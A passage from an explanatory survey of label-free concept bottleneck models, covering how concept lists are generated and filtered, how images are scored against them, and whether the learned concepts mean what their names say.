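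A fifth filter, applied after training, drops concepts that the model failed to learn. The second and third filters use text encoders to turn each phrase into a vector. The similarity of two vectors u and v is their cosine, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. Oikarinen and colleagues combined the cosines from CLIP's text encoder and from an encoder built for comparing sentences.

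The final lists had 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, 824 for CIFAR-100, 2,202 for Places365 and 4,505 for ImageNet. CUB had only 211 for its 200 bird species, because the researchers limited their questions about birds to features.

### From "automobile" to "four wheels"

Oikarinen and colleagues also published every deletion from a new run on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include "automobile". This run began with 177 candidates and ended with 142 concepts, while their main model has 128. The phrases, deletions and totals in this table come from that run, but the choice of phrases for "automobile" is a guess, because they do not say which class or question produced each phrase.

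| Filter | Deleted phrases that probably came from "automobile" | Concepts left, all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | 174 |
| Restating the class | "a car", "car", "cars", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Duplication | "4 wheels", "a gasoline station", "a street", "a strong engine" | 154 |
| Absence | "a mechanic", "passengers", "several seats inside", "windows all around" | 147 |
| After training | "a wheel" | 142 |

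Filtering kept "four wheels", "a gas station", "a road" and "an engine" and removed their duplicates. In the finished model, the concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "four wheels" and "a steering wheel". When the researchers trained a model without any filters, the top concepts were "cars", "car" and "a car", which don't explain the prediction.

The filters make the list easier to read but have little effect on accuracy, which was 86.26% with all of them and 86.56% with none. On ImageNet they cut 9,087 candidates to 4,380.

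Some of the deletions are questionable. The second filter removed "vehicle" for being too close to "automobile" and "animal" for being too close to "dog", although the third question asks for such superclasses. The fourth removed "legs" and "long legs" as absent from the images, although six of the ten classes are animals. The fourth filter measures how strongly CLIP responds to a phrase, and CLIP responds weakly to CIFAR's small, blurry pictures. CLIP is also less reliable for specialist concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of some skin tumours, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues note. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using human concept labels for medical images when such labels are available.

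The list also changes each time it is generated. A second ImageNet list gave almost the same accuracy (71.89%, against 71.95%), but the two models' explanations of the same photographs used partly different concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which still uses these prompts and filters, repeated the procedure five times on CIFAR-100 and found only moderate overlap in meaning between the lists. The explanation a user sees for a prediction therefore depends partly on which list the developers happened to get.

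### Looking concepts up in a knowledge graph

Before GPT-3 became the usual source, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". For each class they collected everything linked to it by one of five relations: what it has, what it is, what it is part of, what properties it has and what it is made of. This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 the resulting model was 60.0% accurate, compared with 52.0% for one built on 170 human-labelled concepts from another dataset.

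ConceptNet works best for common single words, so Oikarinen and colleagues had to look up "great", "white" and "shark" separately for "great white shark". When they replaced GPT-3 with ConceptNet in their own method, accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points on four datasets. On CUB, however, it fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, because ConceptNet has nothing useful on names such as "Groove-billed Ani".

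### Choosing from hundreds of sentences

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduces LaBo, a method in which GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class's appearance, colour, pattern and shape, for about $0.20 per class. A smaller language model splits the sentences into short phrases, and a text search removes class names. LaBo then selects 50 phrases for each class.

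Picking the 50 best phrases one at a time could produce 50 versions of "brown wings", so LaBo scores whole sets. Let S be all the candidate phrases for a class and C the set chosen from them. The score is

F(C) = α Σ_{c∈C} D(c) + β Σ_{s∈S} max_{c∈C} φ(s, c),

where α and β are weights and φ is the cosine similarity of two phrases in CLIP's text encoder.

The first term rewards phrases that single out a few classes. For each phrase c, LaBo averages CLIP's similarity between the phrase and the training images of each class y, then divides each average by the sum over all classes to get the class's share p(y|c). The score D(c) is Σ_y p(y|c) ln p(y|c). With two classes, a phrase that matches both equally scores −0.69, and one whose shares are 90% and 10% scores higher, at −0.33.

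The second term rewards coverage, which is high when every candidate in S has something similar in C. Suppose S contains three candidates for a sparrow: "brown wings", "brown wing feathers" and "short thick bill". The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the third. Choosing "brown wings" alone gives a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.2. Adding "brown wing feathers" raises this by only 0.1, while adding "short thick bill" raises it by 0.7.

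"Brown wing feathers" would have added 2.2 to an empty set but adds only 0.1 once "brown wings" is there. A function with such diminishing returns is called submodular. Formally, if A is contained in B and v is in neither, then

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B).

This property matters because there are too many possible sets of 50 phrases to check them all. A greedy search instead adds, at each step, the phrase that raises the score most. If the function is submodular and adding a phrase never lowers it, the resulting set's score is within a constant factor of the best possible score. D(c) is never positive, so F can fall as phrases are added. Adding the same constant to every D(c) fixes this without changing which set of 50 scores best.

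LaBo's selection of phrases helped most when training images were scarce. With one training image per class, its accuracy averaged 63.0% over 11 datasets, compared with 59.2% for phrases picked at random. With all the training images, the averages were 85.7% and 85.1%.

Neither term measures whether a phrase describes anything visible. Human raters judged 4.8% of LaBo's most heavily weighted concepts to be non-visual and 8.0% to be nonsensical, but some classes were much worse. For the Barberton daisy, the top three concepts were the city it is named after, its membership in the daisy family, and a scientific name that is actually the dandelion's. *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a similar example for birds, "lays 3-5 eggs".

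LaBo nevertheless identified 99.35% of the test flowers correctly. Evidently, a phrase can help CLIP tell classes apart without describing how they look, perhaps because such phrases appeared in captions for pictures of the right flower.

Concepts that restate the class can even improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues also built ImageNet lists from WordNet definitions and Wikipedia sentences. With 16 images per class, these lists gave slightly higher accuracy (73.4% and 73.1%) than the GPT-3 list (72.6%), although raters judged their concepts to be worse. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to the concepts' text embeddings, which lie closer to those of the class names. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) discards every candidate that contains a class name, but a text search cannot catch a Latin name or a synonym. For example, one of LaBo's top concepts for "tiger lily" was the scientific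 name of a lily.

Ambiguous class names cause a different error. GPT-3 described a clergyman for the flower "bishop of Llandaff" until Yang and colleagues added the word "flower" to the prompt. The same problem occurs when concepts come from a list of common words. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the method linked the bird "drake" to "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associated the name more strongly with the musician than with the duck.

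### Finding the concepts first and naming them afterwards

A list written in advance may contain concepts that the image network cannot detect. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) therefore first looks for patterns that CLIP's image network already represents, and then names them.

Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few parts from a large stock. If a is CLIP's vector for an image, the autoencoder computes unit activations h = ReLU(W_Eᵀa), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and rebuilds the vector as â = W_Dᵀh. Training minimises

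‖â − a‖² + λ₁ Σⱼ hⱼ.

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most of the activations to zero. Each of the 8,192 units adds a vector with its own direction in CLIP's space to the reconstruction. Rao and colleagues named each unit after whichever of the 20,000 most common English words had the CLIP text vector closest to that direction. They then used the activations as concept scores for four datasets, training only a new label predictor for each.

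With the same CLIP image network, this model reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.5% for the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues and 68.9% for LaBo. A plain linear classifier on CLIP's features reached 73.3%. The small gap between this model and the linear classifier is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, because the autoencoder is trained to preserve everything in those features, whether or not its units have sensible names.

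The names can only be as precise as the vocabulary. Two units received the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave them different names, while removing "bridge" instead led to names such as "prague" and "lisbon". Some units matched no recognisable concept, and Rao and colleagues found no units as specific as the bird parts in CUB.

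Here too, some concepts restate the class, this time by naming examples of it. In a task that separates land birds from water birds, the five concepts kept for "land bird" were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". The first three are examples of the class, the fourth describes the background, and the last is not an English word.

### Shorter lists

At 50 concepts per class, LaBo's list for CUB has 10,000 entries, which is too long to read in practice. A sparse label predictor makes a long list easier to manage. Oikarinen and colleagues allowed each class only 25 to 35 nonzero weights, so a user can inspect one class at a time, but their ImageNet model still has 34,550 nonzero weights in total.

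Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, shortened the list of concepts. They trained a fixed number of vectors to separate the classes, penalizing any that strayed from the region where CLIP places text, and then replaced each vector with the nearest phrase from a pool generated by GPT-3. With 32 concepts for all 200 bird species, their model was 60.3% accurate, about the same as LaBo with 200 concepts (60.9%). The wording matters more in a short list, since random words did as well as GPT-3's phrases with 512 concepts but much worse with 64.

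Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, let the model's own failures determine what to add. They begin with the units of a sparse autoencoder and a "teacher", an ordinary black-box classifier trained on the same image features. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a linear combination of the concepts chosen so far. Call the remaining error R, a table with one row per training image and one column per class.
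2. Take the images with the largest errors and find the regions that the teacher relies on but the current bottleneck does not.
3. Make a shortlist of unused concepts that are active in those regions.
4. Write aⱼ for the activations of concept j on all the training images, and add the concept with the highest ‖aⱼᵀR‖ / ‖aⱼ‖. This is the concept that best matches the remaining error.

On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws. The fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped in recognizing golf balls. The rounds stop when the bottleneck is nearly as accurate as the teacher or no longer improves.

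At each step, a final round of training keeps only the first few concepts on the list, with the number chosen at random, so the finished model can predict from any number of concepts taken in order from the start. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult picture of a polar bear.

On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the whole autoencoder. The exception was a dataset of skin lesion images, where it needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy. None of the six datasets has more than 102 classes, so it is unclear how few concepts would be enough for all of ImageNet. Stammer and colleagues name the concepts last, when there are few enough for a person to check. They acknowledge that the method cannot find a concept missing from the autoencoder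 and that it reproduces the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises ships by the water around them, AnyBottle will tend to add water as a concept.

### Lists with levels

Other work from 2026 organises the list instead of shortening it. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps the three GPT-3 questions and the 0.85 and 0.9 thresholds. *Concept Flow Models* gives each branching point in a tree of classes its own candidate concepts.

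*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses two levels, so a model can first recognise a dog from general features and then a Tibetan mastiff from specific ones. GPT-4 sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 broader categories and listed features for each category, which added 366 concepts after filtering. The researchers left out even broader categories such as "animal" because the features that define them ("alive", "breathes") are hard to see in a photograph.

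The two-level model of Xie and colleagues reached 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.95% for the single-level model of Oikarinen and colleagues. Xie and colleagues attribute the gain to the hierarchy, because giving the single-level model as many concepts as both levels combined raised its accuracy only to 72.1%. But in their ablation, a two-level model without the extra training terms that make the levels agree reached only 72.0%, which suggests that nearly all of the improvement came from those terms rather than from the second list of concepts.

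Fifty raters compared explanations for 35 images and found the two-level ones more helpful, giving them an average of 3.39 out of 5 for making the prediction understandable, against 2.85 for those from the single-level model. But a hierarchy can make the list much longer. For CUB, the broader level has 559 concepts for 70 groups of birds, more than twice the 211 that describe the 200 species.

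## Scoring concepts on images without concept labels

A list of concepts is useful only once the model can score images on it. Most label-free methods start from a backbone, a pretrained image network, and leave its weights unchanged. They compute the concept scores from the backbone's features, the numbers that an ordinary classifier would turn into a label. A concept predictor g maps the features b(x) of an image x to one score per concept.

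### Concepts as directions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues represent each concept as a direction in the space of features. To find the direction for "stripes", they run 50 images with stripes and 50 without through the backbone and fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the two groups with a flat boundary. The vector at right angles to this boundary, cⱼ, is the concept's direction. The score measures how far the image's features extend along it:

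gⱼ(x) = b(x)·cⱼ / ‖cⱼ‖².

If cⱼ is (2, 0), an image with features (3, 1) scores 6/4 = 1.5, and one with features (−1, 1) scores −0.5.

When the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text vector for "stripes" can serve as cⱼ because it lies in the same space, so no example images are needed. Other backbones have no matching text encoder. For these, *Concepts from Representations* (2026) suggests having a language model read image captions to pick out images that contain the concept, then computing the direction from those images.

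A sparse linear label predictor completes the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the model "post-hoc" because the bottleneck is added after the network's original training. With eight dermatological concepts, it separated malignant from benign skin lesions with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On a second set of skin images, it scored 0.736 and the original scored 0.821, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that it matched the original there too. On CIFAR-100, the model with human-labelled concepts reached 52.0% accuracy, far below the original network's 70.1%.

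To recover such losses, they add an optional residual term r, a second linear model that receives the features directly:

ŷ = f(g(x)) + r(b(x)).

They freeze f and g before fitting r, so r learns only to correct the errors that remain. Adding r raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 68.0%, and it mostly changed predictions that the concept model had been unsure about. But r is a side channel like those in the section on leakage, and it accounts for 16 points of the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

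### Training each score to follow CLIP

The label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues works with any backbone because it uses CLIP only to produce training targets. Once they have a filtered list of concepts, they compute a matrix P with one row per training image and one column per concept:

Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ)·E_T(tⱼ),

where E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders and tⱼ is the text of concept j. For ImageNet, P has about 5.8 billion entries. They are cheap to obtain because CLIP has to encode each image and each phrase only once.

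The concept predictor is a matrix W that multiplies the features, g(x) = W b(x). Each row of W produces the score for one concept, and Oikarinen and colleagues call this unit a neuron. W starts out random. Let qⱼ be the list of neuron j's outputs on all the training images, and Pⱼ the column of CLIP similarities for concept j. Training adjusts W until each qⱼ rises and falls with its Pⱼ, by minimising

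L(W) = −Σⱼ sim(qⱼ, Pⱼ), where sim(q, p) = q̄³·p̄³ / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖).

The bar denotes rescaling the list to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the exponent denotes then cubing every entry. Without the cubing, this would be an ordinary correlation.

The table uses five made-up images to show the effect of cubing. CLIP's rescaled similarity to "striped breast" is high for image 1, moderate for image 2 and low for the rest. Neuron A matches CLIP on image 1, the most striped, but confuses images 2 and 5. Neuron B matches CLIP on the three unstriped images but responds most strongly to image 2.

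| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Plain cosine | Cubed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.75 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | | |
| Neuron A | 1.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Neuron B | 0.5 | 1.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

Plain cosine similarity gives the two neurons the same score. Cubing turns 1.75 into 5.36, 0.5 into 0.13 and −0.75 into −0.42, so image 1 now accounts for 98% of the squared length of CLIP's list, up from 61%. A neuron that misses image 1 is therefore very unlikely to score well, while mistakes on the other four images barely affect its score. This makes sense if CLIP's strongest responses are its most reliable ones. Cubing keeps the sign, so an image with an unusually low similarity would dominate in the same way.

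Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, whose meanings are known because each unit stands for one class. They used each similarity measure to pick the class name that best matched a unit's activations. Averaged over four sets of images, plain cosine picked the right name for 10.4% of the units and cubed cosine for 63.3%. An older measure reached 76.8%, but it can't be used to train W by gradient descent because it is not differentiable.

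After training, they compute the same similarity on validation images and drop every concept below 0.45, a cut-off chosen by hand. In the CIFAR-10 run described in the previous section, this removed "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel". A concept passes if its neuron's response matches CLIP's closely enough, so if CLIP responds to the wrong thing, the neuron will learn to do the same and still pass.

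### A label predictor with few weights

The last step freezes W and fits a linear label predictor on the scores, so this is sequential training with CLIP in place of the annotators. Write V for the predictor's weights, with one row per class, and a for its constant terms. Oikarinen and colleagues minimise

Σᵢ L(V g(xᵢ) + a, yᵢ) + λ [ (1 − α)·½‖V‖² + α‖V‖₁ ].

The bracketed expression is the elastic-net penalty. ‖V‖² is the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large values, and ‖V‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. With α = 0.99, the ‖V‖₁ term accounts for nearly all of the penalty. The researchers choose λ so that each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

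The concept scores are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data. A concept's contribution to a class is its weight times its rescaled score, and the class's total is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most to the woodpecker's total. "A rosy breast" also raised the total, because both its weight and its rescaled score were negative.

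Building such a model took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor. Running the backbone and CLIP over the training images took most of that time. At test time the model needs only the backbone, W and V.

Adding a class normally requires a new row of V and therefore new training images. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids this by mapping text as well as images into the concept space. The model predicts the class whose description best matches the image in that space, so a user can add a class by describing it in words.

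### Accuracy in 2023 and since

Oikarinen and colleagues built the first concept bottleneck model for all of ImageNet. This table compares their models with the standard network and with a standard network whose final layer, like theirs, has 25 to 35 weights per class.

| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 76.13% | 76.70% | 48.56% |
| Standard network, sparse final layer | 74.35% | 75.96% | 38.46% |
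| Label-free model, all weights allowed | 74.09% | 74.25% | 48.25% |
| Label-free model, 25 to 35 weights per class | 71.95% | 74.31% | 43.68% |

The accuracy lost to the bottleneck and to sparsity varies by dataset. On Places365, limiting the number of weights causes nearly all of the 4.9-point loss. This limit causes about half of the loss on ImageNet and none of it on CUB. Removing it makes the model much harder to interpret, though. In one explanation of a poodle photograph, the ten largest contributions made up almost none of the total, and the rest came from 4,512 other concepts.

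Most of their apparent advance on CUB over the post-hoc model, for which they quote 59.6%, comes from the backbone. Their standard network reached 76.7% accuracy, while the original network in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiment reached only 61.2%, although both papers describe their backbone as the same publicly available bird classifier. Each bottleneck model is within about 2.5 points of its own starting network.

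Newer models are considerably more accurate. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, collected these results:

| Model | Type of backbone | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free model, in a later comparison | Convolutional | 67.50% | 58.60% |
| PS-CBM (2026) | Convolutional | 74.00% | 70.10% |
| Hybrid model (2025) | Transformer | 83.67% | 84.25% |
| CBM-Suite (2026) | Transformer | 81.56% | 86.73% |

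The standard networks of 2023 in the previous table are convolutional, the older type of image network. With convolutional backbones, the best method of 2026 beats the label-free method by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 11.5 points on CUB. The models above 80% all use transformers, so part of their lead comes from better features rather than better concept scoring. Cagliyan and colleagues warn that differences in backbones limit such comparisons.

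Better features also make ordinary classifiers more accurate, so these figures do not show that bottleneck models now match them. Tapli and colleagues, who developed CBM-Suite, note that bottleneck models are often still less accurate than a linear classifier on the same features.

Their method changes how g learns. In the label-free model, both steps are linear, so the label depends on V W b(x), and V and W can be multiplied into a single matrix applied to the features. Tapli and colleagues object that this makes the concept layer mathematically redundant. The objection is strong for ImageNet, because 4,505 concept scores can preserve all the information in the backbone's 2,048 features, whatever the concepts are called. In that case, only the limit on the number of weights in V stops the model from acting as an ordinary linear classifier.

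Tapli and colleagues therefore put a non-linear step, a ReLU, between two linear layers in g. They train g to reproduce rescaled CLIP similarities by minimizing the squared error. To recover accuracy, they also train the label predictor to match the outputs of a linear classifier fitted directly to the features. The ReLU prevents the collapse into one matrix, but leakage can still occur, as it did in the parity experiment, where g had two hidden layers.

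### Labels from an object detector

CLIP gives every image some similarity to every phrase, even phrases for things that can't be seen in a photograph, such as "loud music", which was one of the concepts in the label-free models. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced the similarities with yes-or-no labels from an object detector, Grounding DINO. Given an image and a list of phrases, this detector draws a box around each thing that matches a phrase and gives the box a confidence score.

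Their procedure has five steps:

1. Ask a language model for the visual features of each class, as in the label-free method.
2. Run the detector on every training image, with the concepts of that image's own class as the phrases.
3. Discard boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less. A concept gets the label 1 for an image if at least one box for it remains, and 0 otherwise.
4. Drop every concept that has no box in any training image.
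5. Train g on these labels with the usual cross-entropy loss, then freeze it and fit a sparse linear label predictor.

The boxes also provide extra training examples. Srivastava and colleagues sometimes crop an image to one of its boxes and train g to report only the concept in that box. Cropping a fifth of the time barely changed accuracy on CUB, from 75.73% to 75.83%, but cropping every time lowered it to 72.29%.

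To check the labels, the researchers compared the detector's output with CUB's annotations. The detector found 97% of the concepts that the annotations list as present, but only 72% of the concepts it reported were in the annotations. With the threshold raised to 0.20, it found only 87% of the annotated concepts, and the concepts it reported matched the annotations no more often. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in CUB's annotations, but a box around something does not prove that the bird has the named property.

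The second step can also produce wrong labels, because the detector checks each image only for the concepts listed for its class. If the language model lists "black wings" for ravens but not for crows, every crow is labelled 0 for black wings, even though crows have them. To match such labels, g has to distinguish crows from ravens. The majority vote on CUB had a similar effect. CLIP's similarities avoid this problem because CLIP scores every image on every concept, regardless of class.

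Detectors also limit which concepts a model can use. Tapli and colleagues point out that detector-based methods miss context and relations between objects, which often matter for recognising a scene.

With an average of only five nonzero weights per class, VLG-CBM reached 75.79% on CUB and 73.15% on ImageNet, while the label-free method reached 53.51% and 60.30% with the same limit and backbones. It is unclear from these figures how much of the advantage comes from visible concepts and how much from class information in the labels. In the later comparison that Cagliyan and colleagues reproduce, VLG-CBM was ahead of the label-free model on CUB (68.0% against 58.6%) but behind it on ImageNet (65.7% against 67.5%).

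The backbone again matters a great deal. VLG-CBM's CUB accuracy at five weights per class fell from 75.79% to 60.38% when CLIP's image network replaced one trained on birds.

### The same recipe for text

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the label-free recipe to text classification. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A sentence encoder replaces CLIP, and the similarity between its vectors for a review and a concept is the target score. The researchers then train a language model and a concept layer to match these scores, using the cubed cosine similarity, and fit a sparse linear layer to predict the label.

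For the largest dataset, asking a language model about every pair of text and concept would have taken about 267 million requests. The sentence encoder scored all the pairs in 1.6 hours.

Sun and colleagues add a correction step that sets a concept's target to zero if the target is negative or the concept belongs to a different class from the text. On Yelp reviews this raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. The average gain over four datasets was about 3.5 points. But the step uses the class label to rewrite the concept targets, so the concept layer learns partly to predict the class. For example, if a positive review includes a complaint about prices, its target for "overpriced" becomes zero because "overpriced" came from the list for negative reviews.

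Human raters nevertheless judged that the highest-activating texts matched the concept names well, rating them 4.12 out of 5 on average. That test cannot detect the problem because it leaves out texts that contain a concept but score low on it.

Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer in Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. To keep these units from duplicating the concepts, they trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the units, while training the units to make the classifier fail. The concepts in these experiments were the datasets' class labels, such as "sport" or "business" for news, so this part of the work was not label-free.

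Setting one concept unit to a high value then steered the output. For DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, 76% of the generated texts belonged to the intended class, compared with 21% without the adversarial training. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity under another language model, where lower is better. The bottleneck model did worse than the ordinary one on Yelp (13.0 compared with 6.6) and slightly better on DBpedia. The researchers nevertheless say that the bottleneck does not reduce the quality of the text.

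They also built a chatbot with four concept units. Two detect whether a request is benign or harmful, and two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of the test requests correctly, and setting the reply units had the intended effect about 91% of the time. Anyone with access to these units can try to make the replies either benign or toxic.

### Captions as the bottleneck

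Cagliyan and colleagues replace the list of concepts and their scores with captions. A multimodal language model, Qwen3-VL, writes several captions for each image, and a text classifier predicts the label from the captions alone. The researchers prompt Qwen3-VL to describe attributes such as colour, shape and texture and discourage it from naming the object. A filter then replaces any remaining class name or broader category with a neutral phrase such as "the object". For most datasets, Qwen3-VL writes five captions per image with different degrees of randomness, and the method averages the classifier's outputs over them.

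This model reached 73.90% on ImageNet and 76.92% on CUB. To find out which phrases matter, the researchers delete a phrase from a caption and measure how much the output for the correct class falls. They then create the list of concepts for each class by grouping similar phrases, so they don't need a list at the start.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage by construction, because the classifier receives only words and its training cannot influence the captions. This rules out information hidden in the decimals of a score, but the captioning model could still recognise a species and describe its typical plumage, whether or not the photograph shows it. The filter removes the bird's name but leaves such a description in place. The text classifier is also a full neural network, so a user can read all the words it receives but cannot see how they add up to the label, as would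 be possible with a linear label predictor.

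## Whether label-free concepts mean what their names say

A neuron in a label-free model is named "striped breast" because training fitted its output to CLIP's similarity scores for those words. The neuron may not respond to striped breasts, even if the model's task accuracy is high. It might instead respond to body size, or to branches in the background, and still help the label predictor choose the right species, but the model's explanation of that choice would be false.

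### Nonsense in place of concepts

Yan and colleagues tested whether the names matter by replacing the concepts for CUB with nonsense. They made each nonsense concept by drawing one to five words at random from the English vocabulary, then scored the images on it with CLIP as usual. With 512 of these concepts, the same number as the dimensions of CLIP's image features, the model did as well as with GPT-3's phrases. It did little worse with 256 but much worse with 64. Phrases that combined random colours with "wings" did better than random words in short lists but worse in long ones, since wing colour alone cannot separate 200 species.

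Tapli and colleagues used one list of concepts made of random letter strings, such as "psybxtfoxqxlw", and another made of words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. With either list, a bottleneck model with two linear layers was more than 85% accurate on the 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Srivastava and colleagues tested a model without named concepts. They filled the concept layer with random numbers and trained only the label predictor. On CIFAR-10, this model came close to the best achievable accuracy once each class could use enough of the scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on CIFAR-100. Models with named concepts, including label-free models, were only slightly more accurate than models with random layers of the same size.

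### Why random directions are enough

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the backbone gives two features, b₁ and b₂, and an ordinary linear classifier chooses species A whenever 2b₁ − b₂ is positive. Now put two arbitrary scores in between:

- q₁ = b₁ + b₂, with the name "striped breast";
- q₂ = b₁ − 2b₂, with the name "white throat".

Their sum is 2b₁ − b₂. A label predictor that gives each score a weight of 1 therefore reproduces the original classifier exactly. Its explanation would be that the bird belongs to species A because of its striped breast and white throat, although neither score has anything to do with breasts or throats.

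The same algebra works at full size. Let U be the weights of a linear classifier on d features, and let W be a random concept layer with k rows. If k is at least d, then with probability 1 some matrix W⁺ undoes W, so that W⁺W b(x) = b(x). Choosing V = U W⁺ as the label predictor gives

V W b(x) = U W⁺ W b(x) = U b(x),

which is the original classifier again. With fewer concepts than features, the copy is imperfect. For a single output w·b(x), Srivastava and colleagues prove that the best copy has an expected squared error of at most

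λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²,

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero at k = d.

The label-free model for CUB has 211 concepts and a backbone with 512 features, so k/d is 0.41 and the bound allows a sizeable error. But the features of real networks tend to vary in far fewer than d directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if the features lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random scores are enough to recover them exactly. This would explain why accuracy fell so little when Yan and colleagues halved their list of random words.

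Tapli and colleagues' non-linear concept predictor blocks this particular shortcut. With nonsense concepts, its accuracy on the ImageNet subset fell by about 25 points, while the linear model's accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the non-linear step makes predictions depend on the concepts. But the non-linear model was still right about 60% of the time with nonsense concepts, compared with 1% for guessing, so the scores carried a good deal of information about the class even though their names were meaningless.

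They also propose a check on the concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest similarity scores, turn them into shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy, which is at most ln 100, or 4.61. A low value means a few concepts stand out. With the image-text model SAIL, entropy on the ImageNet subset was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, which most label-free models use, the check hardly works. GPT-3's concepts and Roman law both had an entropy of 4.48, and on CUB the legal terms (4.42) looked slightly more suitable than the birds' annotated attributes (4.46).

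### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Undoing a random layer generally takes a weight on every score. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models only after limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. For n classes and label-predictor weights V,

NEC = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Vᵢⱼ ≠ 0],

where the bracket counts 1 if the weight is nonzero and 0 otherwise. The label-free ImageNet model, with 34,550 nonzero weights for 1,000 classes, has an NEC of about 35. Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough for a person to read every concept behind a prediction.

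| Accuracy at NEC = 5 | CUB, bird-trained backbone | CUB, CLIP backbone | ImageNet, standard backbone | ImageNet, CLIP backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concept layer | 68.91% | 25.37% | 41.49% | 18.04% |
| Label-free model | 53.51% | 31.35% | 60.30% | 52.88% |
| LaBo | – | 41.97% | – | 24.27% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79% | 60.38% | 73.15% | 59.74% |

The random layer comes last in three of the four columns, as expected, but in the first it beats the label-free model by 15 points. This is probably because the backbone had already learned to separate the same 200 species, so even a few random directions per species preserve much of that information. VLG-CBM's 75.79% is only about 7 points above the random layer's 68.91%. An accuracy at low NEC is hard to interpret without the random layer's result on the same backbone.

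The limit can also lower a model's score because of its design. The short-list model of Yan and colleagues scored 3.63% on CUB with CLIP features, well below the random layer's score. Its label predictor connects every class to every concept, so an NEC of 5 left it with five concepts in total for 200 species.

A low NEC does make an explanation complete. Many papers show only the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether those five are enough by deleting all but the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of the predictions from Yan and colleagues' model. It changed only 0.12% of the predictions from VLG-CBM, which was already trained at an NEC of 5.

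*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* removes the freely fitted label predictor instead. A second concept layer computes each class's weights from its name or description, so no separate step fits weights that could undo a random layer. With five concepts per class, the model averaged 71.08% over four benchmarks, 2.48 points more than VLG-CBM. However, the training objective rewards both concept layers for predicting the right class, so class information can still enter the scores.

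### Scores compared with human annotation

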